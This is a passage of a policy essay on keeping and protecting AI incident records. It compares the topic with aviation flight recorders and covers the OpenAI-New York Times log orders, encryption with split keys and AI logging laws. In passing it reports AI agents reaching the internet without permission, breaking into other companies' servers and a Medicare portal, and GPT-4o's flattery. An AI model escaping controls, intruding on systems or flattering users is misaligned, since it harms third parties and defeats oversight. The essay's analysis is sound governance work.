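BEA describes what a readout check might cover: whether each parameter is where the layout puts it, whether the conversions give sensible values, whether the patterns make sense in different phases of flight, and whether any stretches are unreadable or out of order. The check must use the protected recorder's own data, because a good copy in the quick access recorder doesn't show that the protected recorder's copy is good. An AI company should likewise test the archived records, not the dashboard its engineers look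 at every day.

Fire and stall warnings don't normally sound on routine flights, so an ordinary recording doesn't show whether the recorder would register one. Technicians have to simulate the signals. The equivalents in an AI service are refused tool calls, safety filters that block an answer, and emergency stops. A company could stage a session containing all of these and, a month later, ask someone from outside the team to reconstruct it using only the logs and the documentation.

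It should also draw old sessions at random and ask the outsider the questions in the table above. If the outsider can answer them for all 60 sessions in a sample, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of its records are unreadable. CISA's guidance includes a checklist for the same purpose, with items such as whether an agency would notice if its logging had deteriorated.

### Is it too early for a standard?

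Engineers who object to a standard can point to OpenTelemetry's history. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider from "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name" and changed how the conventions represent a conversation. Support for MCP arrived only in version 1.39, so a standard fixed at version 1.37 would have had no agreed way to describe one of the main ways agents now reach their tools. The project asks software built on version 1.36 or earlier to keep producing the old format unless its operator chooses otherwise, so an investigator may find both sets of names in the records of a single incident.

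Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" safety claims in audits may be premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A logging standard written now could also be premature, reflecting what engineers find easy to record, and companies might then treat anything it leaves out as unnecessary.

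The objection is strong against a long list of compulsory fields, but much weaker against a rule that every company must document its own format. FRED sets that kind of rule for recording systems. An aircraft can record whatever its designers choose, provided that a file describes the data in a form other people's software can use. A description format can accommodate both the early metal-foil recorders, which tracked five or six measurements, and later ones, which tracked several hundred.

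A modest standard for AI logs would fix only the times, identifiers and format version in each record, and leave the other fields to a published description. Companies could then add and rename fields freely. They would have to keep each old description for as long as any record uses it, but the descriptions are small enough to keep forever.

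## How can records of millions of users be kept without exposing them?

A log that an outside investigator can easily read is also easy for a thief, an employee or an opposing lawyer to read. Aviation deals with this danger mainly through laws that restrict who may hear a cockpit recording and what they may use it for.

### What the law promises pilots

American law forbids the NTSB to release the audio and also restricts its use in lawsuits. Each side in a lawsuit normally has to give the other relevant evidence before trial, but Section 1154 of Title 49 of the US Code largely exempts cockpit recordings. A judge may order disclosure only after examining the material in private and finding that a party couldn't get a fair trial without it, and must then limit its use to that case. The FAA's operating rules also prevent the agency from using a voice recording to fine a pilot or take away a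 licence. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, other countries are to reserve cockpit recordings for accident investigation unless a designated authority decides that disclosure is worth the harm it may do to future investigations.

Pilots' unions still opposed longer recording. A two-hour recorder holds little besides the flight under investigation, and American rules ban non-essential conversation below 10,000 feet. A 25-hour recorder also holds hours of talk at cruising altitude, where the ban doesn't apply, and often conversations among other crews who flew the same aircraft that week.

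An AI service's logs contain private information about its users and about the people they mention. In late 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), and they told it about some of the most personal parts of their lives. A user who asks how to help a sister with bipolar disorder discloses the sister's diagnosis, and the sister can't ask for its deletion because she doesn't know it was recorded.

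Almost none of this data relates to an incident. In the earlier example of a service with 10 million sessions a day, 100 of them harmful, 99.999% of sessions are harmless. By contrast, nearly everyone heard in the last two hours of a cockpit recording from a crash was on the aircraft that crashed.

Nor did any equivalent of Section 1154 stand in the way when The New York Times wanted ChatGPT's records for a copyright case.

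### The order to stop deleting

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to build their models. Other publishers joined. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduced their articles for users, but OpenAI was routinely deleting some of those logs.

In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop the deletions. OpenAI answered that it had no existing way to preserve only the conversations that referred to the publishers' articles, according to The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026). Ona Wang, the magistrate judge in charge of discovery, refused to order wholesale preservation but asked whether OpenAI could segregate the conversations that users wanted deleted, or anonymise them.

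By May, OpenAI had still not said that it would. On May 13, *Order* (Wang, 2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order covered conversations that users had asked OpenAI to delete and any that privacy laws might require it to delete.

The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, along with most business use of OpenAI's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for universities, and customers with zero data retention.

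OpenAI (2025) asked Wang to reconsider the next day, arguing that the order would make it break commitments to hundreds of millions of people, businesses, schools and governments. She refused, and on June 26 the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her order. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The same reasoning applies to incidents, since anyone who has misused an agent has a motive to delete the transcript. But many more people have a motive to delete conversations that are simply private, such as those about an embarrassing medical problem.

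OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. For the 136 days before that, deleting a conversation only hid it from the user. After the duty ended, OpenAI still kept some data created from April to September because the Times was demanding it. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the data, and that it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

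The order was so broad partly because OpenAI said it couldn't select records more narrowly. An AI company that can place a hold on chosen sessions, and seal them during the legal dispute, can offer a judge a narrower alternative.

### Twenty million conversations

Handing over conversations exposes them to much more risk than preserving them does. According to National Law Review, the publishers first asked for 120 million logs, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI says the Times had originally demanded 1.4 billion. The 20 million logs were to be a random sample of consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024.

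In October 2025 OpenAI changed its position and proposed to search the sample itself and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It argued that 99.99% of the transcripts were irrelevant, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. That would still leave as many as 2,000 relevant ones, and the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI to find them.

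On November 7, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, and in December she refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). She also ordered it to give the same logs to a separate group of plaintiffs in the consolidated litigation. OpenAI (2025) challenged both orders, and Stein affirmed them on January 5, 2026. National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) describes the safeguards behind the decision: the sample was a tiny fraction of tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and a protective order limited who could read the rest. Stein found that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

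A New York Times spokesperson told Fox News that no user's privacy was at risk (*OpenAI accuses NY Times of wanting to invade millions of users' privacy*). Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* argued that removing names from such chats doesn't make them anonymous.

At first OpenAI removed far more than names from the ChatGPT logs. On January 15, Judge Wang called the redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo them and redact less, according to *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026). The publishers put the number of redactions at about 19 billion, or 950 per conversation.

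In July 2026 The New York Times and the other publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it kept deleting logs after the May order and had to replace 10% of the sample because of deletions and processing errors. They also alleged that it hid two older collections of de-identified conversations, about 10 million and 78 million, which it could already search. OpenAI called the accusation of concealment false and said the publishers were seeking conversations unrelated to the case. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the Times had by then spent more than $28 million on its lawsuits against AI companies.

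The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample at all, but OpenAI relied on it in October. Its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). As of November 2, the judge had not yet ruled on whether central issues could be decided without a trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

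If the sample is sound and the expert missed nothing, 24 reproductions in 20 million conversations imply a true rate between 0.8 and 1.8 per million. A much smaller sample could not have provided such useful evidence about a rare behaviour. However, for each reproduction found, OpenAI handed over more than 800,000 conversations without one. The publishers can reasonably reply that paraphrases and summaries of their articles matter too, and that a count from logs the defendant chose, replaced and redacted is weak evidence.

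The sample also ends in November 2024, months before the preservation order. The order could have saved a conversation for the sample only if the user deleted it after May 13, 2025. By late October, OpenAI had not given the publishers or the court any of the April–September data in the special store. Hundreds of millions of people lost the ability to delete their conversations, and there is little sign so far that anyone learned anything from the ones they tried to delete.

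### Customers who leave no record

The order had no effect on customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had stored none of their prompts or answers. OpenAI and Anthropic offer this arrangement to business customers they approve, but not to consumers.

The provider will still store data if the law requires it, and some features, such as files that remain available between calls, can't work without storage. In 2025 OpenAI's documentation also allowed the company to keep an image for human review if software flagged it as possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic's most capable models, as described earlier, have not been available on these terms since June 2026.

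Ezell and colleagues suggest restricting who is eligible for zero data retention. Their stated reason is to prevent incidents, since a provider that vets applicants strictly can turn away some who would misuse a model. They concede that a fuller investigation may be impossible where nobody stored the data, which is also a good argument for restriction. If an agent breaks into a server and its customer has zero data retention, the provider can't reconstruct the agent's instructions even on the first day.

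A hospital could reasonably object that its patients' confidentiality matters every day, while an investigation may never happen, and that it can keep its own transcripts. A provider could therefore grant zero data retention on condition that the customer keeps transcripts for six months to a year and can produce them, at least for agents that act on other people's systems. This would work for the hospital, but a customer who intends harm would promise to keep the transcripts and then delete them, so the vetting that Ezell and colleagues propose would still be necessary.

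Broad preservation orders may leave investigators with fewer records in later cases. After the May 2025 order, any business that worried about its prompts turning up in someone else's lawsuit had a new reason to ask for zero data retention.

### Taking out the names

Redaction removes identifying details from a transcript. Pseudonymisation replaces them with codes, so that "Maria" becomes "Person 1" throughout. If the codes stay the same across sessions, an investigator can trace one user's conversations over months, which an inquiry into a case like Adam Raine's would require.

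Automatic redaction misses some identifying details. If software finds 99% of them and a conversation contains ten, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Among 20 million such conversations, almost 2 million would still contain an identifying detail.

Even after every name and number is removed from a record, the remaining content can identify the user. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million search queries from some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Two New York Times reporters identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in her town and for several people with her surname. A conversation with an AI model usually contains far more about a person than a list of searches.

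Language models have made this kind of detective work easy. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave GPT-4 Reddit comments and asked it to infer attributes such as the writer's location, age and income. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Giving a user the same pseudonym in every session adds to the risk, because each session supplies more clues.

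Heavier redaction reduces the risk but also removes evidence, as Wang found. In an agent's transcript, the same detail is often both identifying and evidence. For example, the address of the server that an agent entered identifies the victim, but an investigator needs it. An AI service should therefore leave the stored transcript intact, apart from passwords and keys, and redact copies for particular readers. Someone other than the company under investigation should choose what to remove.

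### Counting without reading

Many questions about a service can be answered without anyone reading a conversation. Clio, a system Anthropic described in 2024, analyses use in aggregate. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then discards groups with too few users or conversations and checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Staff can learn, for example, that many people ask for help with visa applications without seeing anyone's application.

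In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also revealed a network of accounts using Claude to write spam for search engines. No single conversation in that network looked alarming, so a classifier that scored them one at a time might have flagged none of them. This kind of analysis is a good substitute for keeping everyone's transcripts when a change affects a whole service, as when flattery became more common after the GPT-4o update.

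Clio's privacy depends on models following instructions to omit private details, which they sometimes fail to do. Google researchers tried to provide a firmer guarantee with a similar system called Urania, published in 2025. It uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the results. For any possible result S, and any two sets of data, D and D′, that differ only in one person's records,

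P(S | D) ≤ e^ε × P(S | D′).

A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 1, adding one person's records can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely.

The formula also shows why such a system can't detect an isolated incident. Suppose its alarm has a 1% chance of going off when nothing is wrong. If one user's agent breaks into a server, that chance rises to at most 2.7%. Clio's rule about small groups has a similar effect, because both methods deliberately hide individual cases, including a single break-in.

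Aggregate analysis also has to run before the text is deleted, because the summaries that remain may not contain what a new question requires. The analysis can also leave out customers with zero data retention, some of whom Anthropic excluded from Clio.

### A key for every session

Encryption can keep a transcript intact while making it unreadable to almost everyone. The following design uses a separate key for each session, so the service can delete or open one session's transcript without affecting the others.

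When a session ends, the recorder generates a random 32-byte key and encrypts the transcript with it. It puts the encrypted text in an archive and the key in a separate, closely guarded store. For a service with 10 million sessions a day, 30 days of keys take up 9.6 gigabytes. During those 30 days the company's monitoring software can fetch keys and read sessions, so the encryption protects users from someone who steals the archive, but not yet from the company.

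On day 30, the key store destroys the key unless a trigger has fired. Copies of the encrypted text may survive in the archive and in several backups, but nobody can read them. Destroying a 32-byte key is also much simpler than rewriting a packed archive file, and the company can do it earlier if a user requests deletion. If the recorder calculates its hash chain from the encrypted text, the chain can still be verified after the key is destroyed.

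This works only if the company destroys every copy of the key, including those in backups of the key store. The keys must also be independent of one another. *Agent Flight Recorder* gives each event its own key but calculates all of them from a master secret. That lets an operator disclose three events out of a thousand without exposing the others. However, anyone with the master secret can recalculate a destroyed key, so the scheme is unsuitable for deletion. According to the paper, if a court also compels disclosure of a batch's intermediate key, every event in that batch becomes readable.

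If a trigger fires before day 30, the key store splits the session's key, k, into two shares. It generates a random number, r, of the same length and compares it with k bit by bit, writing 0 where they match and 1 where they differ, an operation called XOR. One holder receives r, the other receives k XOR r, and the key store destroys k. For example, if the key is 1011 and the random number is 0110, the shares are 0110 and 1101. Combining the shares by XOR gives 1011 again. A single share reveals nothing about the key, because every possible key is still equally likely.

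One holder could be a body that investigates AI incidents, and the other a privacy trustee that checks whether each request is justified. Neither could open a session alone, and the company couldn't open it at all. But if either holder lost its share, the transcript would be lost too. Adi Shamir's 1979 secret-sharing method solves this by treating the key as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Three holders each get a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line, and so the key, but a single point doesn't narrow down the key because a line through it could cross the axis at any height.

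### An investigation that begins on day 60

Suppose an agent breaks into a small company's server on day 0, and the company notices and complains on day 60. The table shows what investigators could read.

| Record | Readable on day 60? |
|---|---|
| The agent's session, if a trigger preserved it | Yes, if both holders agree |
| The agent's session, if nothing preserved it by day 30 | No |
| A linked session from day 10 | Only if a hold covered it by day 40 |
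| Any session from day 45 | Yes, because the company still has the key |
| Hashes, times and session identifiers | Yes, for every session |

With the classifier from the earlier example, which flags 80% of harmful sessions, there is an 80% chance that investigators could open this one. They would see one conversation, or a few linked ones, and nobody else's. The classifier would also have preserved about 10,000 harmless sessions from the same day, but those would stay sealed. A false alarm would therefore expose people much less than in an ordinary archive.

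In the other 20% of cases, the hash proves that the session took place and that the encrypted text is genuine, but nobody can read the text. Investigators would have to rely on the victim's logs and any the deployer kept. Encryption doesn't extend a 30-day window. Under this design, the key to the session in which OpenAI's agents left their first note would have been deleted on June 11, more than five weeks before OpenAI detected their activity.

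For sessions like that one, the company could split every key on day 30 and have the holders destroy their shares on day 365. Each holder would need about 107 gigabytes for a year's shares from the service in the example. On day 60, investigators could then open any session, flagged or not. But two organisations acting together, or under a court order, could read any conversation from the past year. That loss of privacy seems reasonable for records of agents that can act on other people's systems. It is much harder to justify for conversations about health or marriage, and a company using this scheme could not honestly tell users that it deletes their conversations after 30 days.

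Encryption also makes it harder to find the right session from a victim's report. The service would need a readable index of the addresses its agents contacted, which can itself reveal that someone used a clinic's website. The recorder could instead store a hash of each address, made with a secret key. The key's holder could then look up the victim's address without browsing the whole list, although a dishonest holder could still test addresses one by one.

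Split keys don't protect copies that already exist, so a transcript that an engineer exported on day 5 stays readable whatever happens to the key. A court could also order the company to stop destroying keys, much as Wang ordered OpenAI to stop deleting logs. The conversations would at least remain sealed while the parties argued about which to open. But a judge may be more willing to order a hold that looks harmless, so better encryption could lead to more preservation.

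OpenAI said in November 2025 that it was working on a stricter arrangement, in which users' devices would encrypt their messages so that even the company couldn't read them. It planned to detect safety problems automatically and send only serious ones, such as threats to life, to a few human reviewers. If the software missed something, investigators would need the user's device or key to read the messages. A bereaved father might still be able to read his son's conversations on his son's phone, but someone who had used an agent to attack a company would be unlikely to hand over the key.

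### What does a service need to keep?

Under the data minimisation principle in Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data must be "limited to what is necessary" for a stated purpose. A company may keep the data in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. People can demand erasure, except of data that someone needs for a legal claim. Pseudonymised records still count as personal data if someone holds the means to identify people in them, and so would a transcript whose key is split into two shares.

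The best argument for keeping little is that "in case of an incident" can be used to justify keeping anything about anyone for any length of time. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar argument in *Digital Rights Ireland* in 2014. An EU directive had required telecoms companies to keep records of everyone's calls and messages for six months to two years, to help investigate serious crime. The court struck it down, partly because it covered people with no connection to any crime. An AI service's transcripts reveal more than those records did, because they include everything people said, which the telecoms records left out.

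The OpenAI case adds a practical reason, which is that a record's original purpose does little to limit later demands for it. Users' conversations were preserved and sampled for a dispute about newspaper articles, which had nothing to do with anyone's safety. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, criticized OpenAI in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, saying that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data to begin with.

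People harmed by an AI service also have rights, and some of them never used it. If an agent breaks into someone's server, the owner has no transcript and no say in when the provider deletes it. Users may also need the record to defend themselves, for example if an agent moved money in their name without being told to. Whether keeping a record is "necessary" depends on the purpose. Finding out why an agent attacked a stranger is a serious purpose, and a 30-day window can be too short for it. Minimisation can also benefit a company that would rather not have the evidence.

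*The Documentation Paradox*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the bank lawyer Patrick Meson, tries to address that last danger. Where the law doesn't require records, Meson recommends that companies set their AI tools to create fewer lasting ones and delete them by default, but suspend deletion as soon as a duty to preserve arises. A court sanctioned Google in its litigation with Epic Games for failing to control automatic deletion of staff chats. Meson was writing about companies' internal records, such as meeting transcripts. The rule is harder to apply to an AI incident that nobody has discovered, because the record disappears before any duty to preserve it arises.

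In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice again rejected general retention of communications records for fighting crime, but it allowed governments to require targeted retention and, when investigating serious crime, a "quick freeze" of data that companies already hold. A trigger that preserves particular sessions is close to a quick freeze, and a longer window for high-risk agents resembles targeted retention. The comparison isn't exact, because the court was ruling on what governments may require, not on what a company may choose to keep for its own safety work. The ruling still suggests that a service would find it easier to defend a long retention window for agents that can act on outside systems than for everyone's conversations.

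Neither approach controls what happens to a record after it is preserved. A statute protects pilots by keeping most cockpit recordings out of unrelated lawsuits. An AI company can encrypt its transcripts and divide the keys, but promising users that only safety investigators will read the transcripts doesn't exempt them from discovery.

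## What do laws and official guidance already require?

NTSB regulations require an American airline to notify the board immediately of any accident, and of certain incidents such as a flight control failure. The airline must then preserve the wreckage and all related records, including the contents of both flight recorders, until the board takes custody of them or releases them. FAA rules require airlines to keep the recorded data for at least 60 days, and either agency can extend that period.

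That duty would achieve little without other rules to ensure there is something to preserve. Large airliners must carry recorders, crews must run them for the whole flight, and a modern data recorder must store more than 80 listed measurements. The duty still fails when nobody recognises an incident in time to save the recording, as happened after the Air Canada near-miss at San Francisco.

Legislators and officials have begun to write similar rules for AI, but so far they have dealt with logging and incident reporting separately. A European company may have to keep logs without any rule requiring it to set them aside after an incident. In California, a company may have to report an incident even if it kept no logs of it.

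### Six months, for some systems

Under Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, though data protection law can override this minimum.

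These duties don't apply yet, although many practitioners expected them to start on August 2, 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026), a tutorial from a legal technology publication, explains that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Six months would have been long enough for the developer or operator in four of the five datable incidents described earlier, all except Claude's January break-in. But the rule wouldn't cover most of those incidents. The Act's high-risk list covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring, exam marking and border control, and doesn't normally include general chatbots or coding agents. The Act also generally exempts testing and development before a product reaches the market, and the slowest discoveries of 2026 all involved a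 developer's own tests or internal use.

Logs can be lost even when a system is on the list. Suppose a software firm builds a hiring tool on another company's model and sells it to employers. Under the Act, the firm is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The company that made the underlying model is neither, so its logs of the same calls probably fall outside Article 19, and it could delete them after 30 days. If the tool unfairly rejects an applicant on January 10, 2028, and the applicant complains in August, the firm and the employer may both have deleted their logs in July. The Act also requires the retention period to suit the system's purpose, so a regulator could argue that six months was too short for hiring, where complaints often come late. Companies won't know how much longer they must keep the logs until a regulator or a court decides.

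The EU has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Their developers must document serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, explains how to comply. Signatories promise to keep documentation of relevant information about a serious incident for at least five years. These provisions would cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face much better than the high-risk rules do. But the five-year minimum applies only to what a developer has gathered about an incident it knows of. The code sets no minimum period for keeping ordinary transcripts, which might reveal an incident the developer hasn't yet discovered.

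In the United States, the closest equivalent to the European minimum is M-26-14, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum on keeping logs for a year, which binds only federal agencies. California's SB 53, the first state law on frontier AI safety, requires developers who redact parts of a safety document before publishing it to keep the full version for five years, but this rule doesn't cover transcripts, which a developer could delete after a day without violating it.

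### What counts as an incident?

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. The provider normally has up to 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only ten if someone has died and two if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. Article 73 is not part of the postponed chapter, but it will probably have little effect until the rules defining high-risk systems apply.

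The provider must also investigate, and while it does, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes unless it informs the authorities first. This is the closest European AI law comes to aviation's ban on disturbing wreckage, but it doesn't explicitly cover logs. A provider that left its model untouched while an automatic job deleted the transcripts would not obviously breach it. A regulator might argue that the duty to cooperate with investigators covers the transcripts too. No such argument is needed under the airline rule, which explicitly covers recordings.

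California's definition is much narrower. Under SB 53, a "critical safety incident" must generally involve death or bodily injury from stolen weights or a loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

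The attack on Hugging Face did not qualify for mandatory reporting, according to California officials cited in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Agents had broken into another company's servers, but nobody was hurt. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. Airlines must report many events in which nobody is hurt, because these may reveal a fault that could later kill someone.

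New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, the newest of the three state laws, also requires incident reports. A short deadline gives investigators a better chance of finding records intact, but it starts only when the developer learns of an incident. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by August 12. If a 15-day rule had covered the breach, the report would have been due by August 27, two weeks before OpenAI told Services Australia. A 72-hour rule would have made it due by August 15. Neither deadline would have made OpenAI find the breach sooner. Under the Californian law, the report goes to the state, which might not pass it on to the owner of the portal.

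None of these deadlines discourages a company from leaving its transcripts unsearched and deleting them quickly. If the company never searches them, it has little to report, and once they are deleted, nobody else can search them.

Federal agencies proposed a more useful trigger in October 2026. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test AI agents, defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits or safeguards. It need not affect anyone outside the company. The agencies also define a near-miss, which stops short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. (They write of "super intelligence" instead of AI, because an executive order of September 29 told agencies to use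 that term.)

Agents at OpenAI reached the open internet without permission on May 26, which looks like a control incident under this definition, although it harmed nobody. If the company had applied the definition and preserved the agents' records that day, it would have saved the first note on their message board.

The definition also excludes actions that result from hidden instructions in an email or web page. NIST, NSA and CISA treat these as instructed actions, so EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, would not count as a control incident. This is sensible because an outsider caused the harm and ordinary security procedures apply. But someone has to read the transcript to find out whether an agent was following hidden instructions, so a company should preserve the record before deciding which category applies.

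Neither the GPT-4o update nor the conversations in *Raine v. OpenAI* would fit this definition, because no agent escaped in either case. Under the European code, a signatory that learned of a death linked to its model would have ten days to report it. California's SB 243, a separate law on companion chatbots, will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. The law bars personal information from these reports, so they could reveal an increase across a whole service but would not help a parent trying to understand one death.

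### Who holds the record?

No AI rule described here requires a company to hand its logs to an independent body after an incident, whereas airlines must hand over their flight recorders. Under the AI Act, the provider and the deployer each keep their own logs. An authority can demand access to the provider's logs through a reasoned request, but only to the extent that the provider controls them. If the provider has arranged to control none, the authority has to seek them from the deployer.

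Illinois's law also requires an annual independent audit, according to *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026). The auditor may well discover that a company's logging is poor. But if the company deletes transcripts after 30 days, an auditor who visits once a year can examine only about 8% of the year's sessions. For the rest, the auditor must rely on whatever the company chose to keep.

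The October guidance encourages companies to work with independent external auditors and evaluators. Practice 4 covers validating and securing the monitors themselves, which is also relevant to recorders because a monitor that an agent can switch off can't be relied on to record what happened. The technical controls include routing any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway.

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies caution companies against relying solely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Chris Painter, METR's president, had told Congress earlier that month that frontier companies did almost exactly that because people couldn't keep up with the volume of data. Critics complain that Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few small research groups, including METR, when they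 could hire established incident response firms. An investigation like the one into the Hugging Face attack requires securing a server and its logs and working out why a model acted as it did. Established firms would probably be better at the first task, though they may have less experience with the second.

NSA (2026) "strongly encourage[s]" every organisation that uses AI to adopt these practices, but a company that ignores them breaks no law.

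Practice 5 is to collect, retain and analyse evidence, and the agencies place it in the "respond" stage, after detection. That is the right time for a hold but too late to begin recording. Amazon Web Services (2026), which has an interest because it sells logging tools, told a NIST workshop in May that its customers lacked an evidence trail for AI, including logs of prompts and outputs, model version histories and traces of agents' decisions. It warned in its slides that such evidence "does not exist" if a company hasn't collected it before an incident.

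### What must a log contain?

The AI Act states what logs are for and mostly leaves their contents to the provider. Logs must record events relevant to identifying risks and major changes, monitoring the product after sale, and supporting the deployer's oversight. The provider's instructions must also explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. This requirement is one of the more useful ones for an outside investigator, because such instructions are a modest version of the data frame layout that accompanies a flight recorder. The technical standards that might fill in the details are still being developed.

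The Act does list the required contents for one kind of system. A remote biometric identification system, such as one that searches for faces in a crowd, must record when each use started and ended, which reference database it searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. An innocent person whom the police stopped after a false match could use all of these records. The list doesn't require the system to keep inputs that produced no match, so investigators might be unable to find out how often it missed the person it was looking for. Protecting the privacy of everyone else in the crowd is a good reason to accept this gap.

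Outside this list, two companies can both comply with Article 12 and keep very different evidence. A sample essay in ComplexDiscovery's tutorial describes the choices engineers make, such as whether to store a prompt or only its hash. Another choice is whether to record when a request for human approval appeared on the approver's screen. If the log contains only the approver's name and the time of approval, the company can prove that someone approved the action, but nobody can tell whether that person spent ten minutes on it or one second.

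The essay goes further and calls an agent's log the "first draft of its operator's defense". The tutor in the exercise rightly rejects the implied motive, because most engineers choose log settings based on debugging needs and cost. Investigators should still ask for the logging configuration along with the logs. If the configuration changed in March, a field may be missing from April's records only because the software had stopped collecting it.

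The European code of practice is more specific. It says a signatory's incident documentation should cover the chain of events, the model involved, the harm, and the likely root cause, including the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguard that failed. A developer can provide this only if the transcript still exists when the investigation starts.

### What will prosecutors ask?

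On December 3, 2026, US Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of how it used AI. This account includes what the system did and the instructions, decisions and warnings of the people involved (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*).

The memo creates no new legal obligations and does not require any particular method of keeping records. It matters because prosecutors consider how well a company tried to prevent and detect crime when they decide whether to charge it and on what terms to settle. The memo adds AI records to that assessment, so a company with poor ones may get less credit for its compliance programme.

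Robinson gives the example of an agent that changes the price in a supplier's contract, emails the supplier and places the order overnight, with no employee involved. If investigators later suspect fraud, they will want to know what the agent's instructions were. The memo's sample questions include whether independent staff could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside companies, and whether the company could preserve evidence once an investigation began.

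Blanche singles out zero data retention. Prosecutors are to ask whether choosing it was reasonable given the risks, and whether the company kept other evidence. A hospital that used it to protect patients, but logged its agents' actions on its own servers, should be able to justify the choice. That would be much harder for a trading firm that used it for agents with authority to move money and kept no records itself. The memo therefore gives customers who use zero data retention a reason to keep their own logs, since the provider can't keep them.

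It is not yet clear how prosecutors will treat a company that deleted records to comply with privacy law, and Robinson lists this among the things to watch. A European subsidiary could find that one authority wanted its transcripts deleted and another viewed it less favorably for deleting them. The best protection is probably to write down what the company will keep, and why, when it chooses its retention window.

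The memo will matter in only a small share of AI incidents, because most are not federal crimes. It states that unexpected behaviour by an AI system doesn't create criminal liability on its own. Older laws have similar limits. Anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years, but routine deletion without that intent is not a crime. In civil cases, federal courts can penalise a party that failed to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it should have expected a lawsuit, but a company that doesn't know about an incident usually has no reason to expect a lawsuit over it.

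### The evidence nobody has to keep

LaRoche argues that the three state laws leave a forensic gap. They require developers to report safety incidents but don't specify what investigation should follow or what evidence developers must keep.

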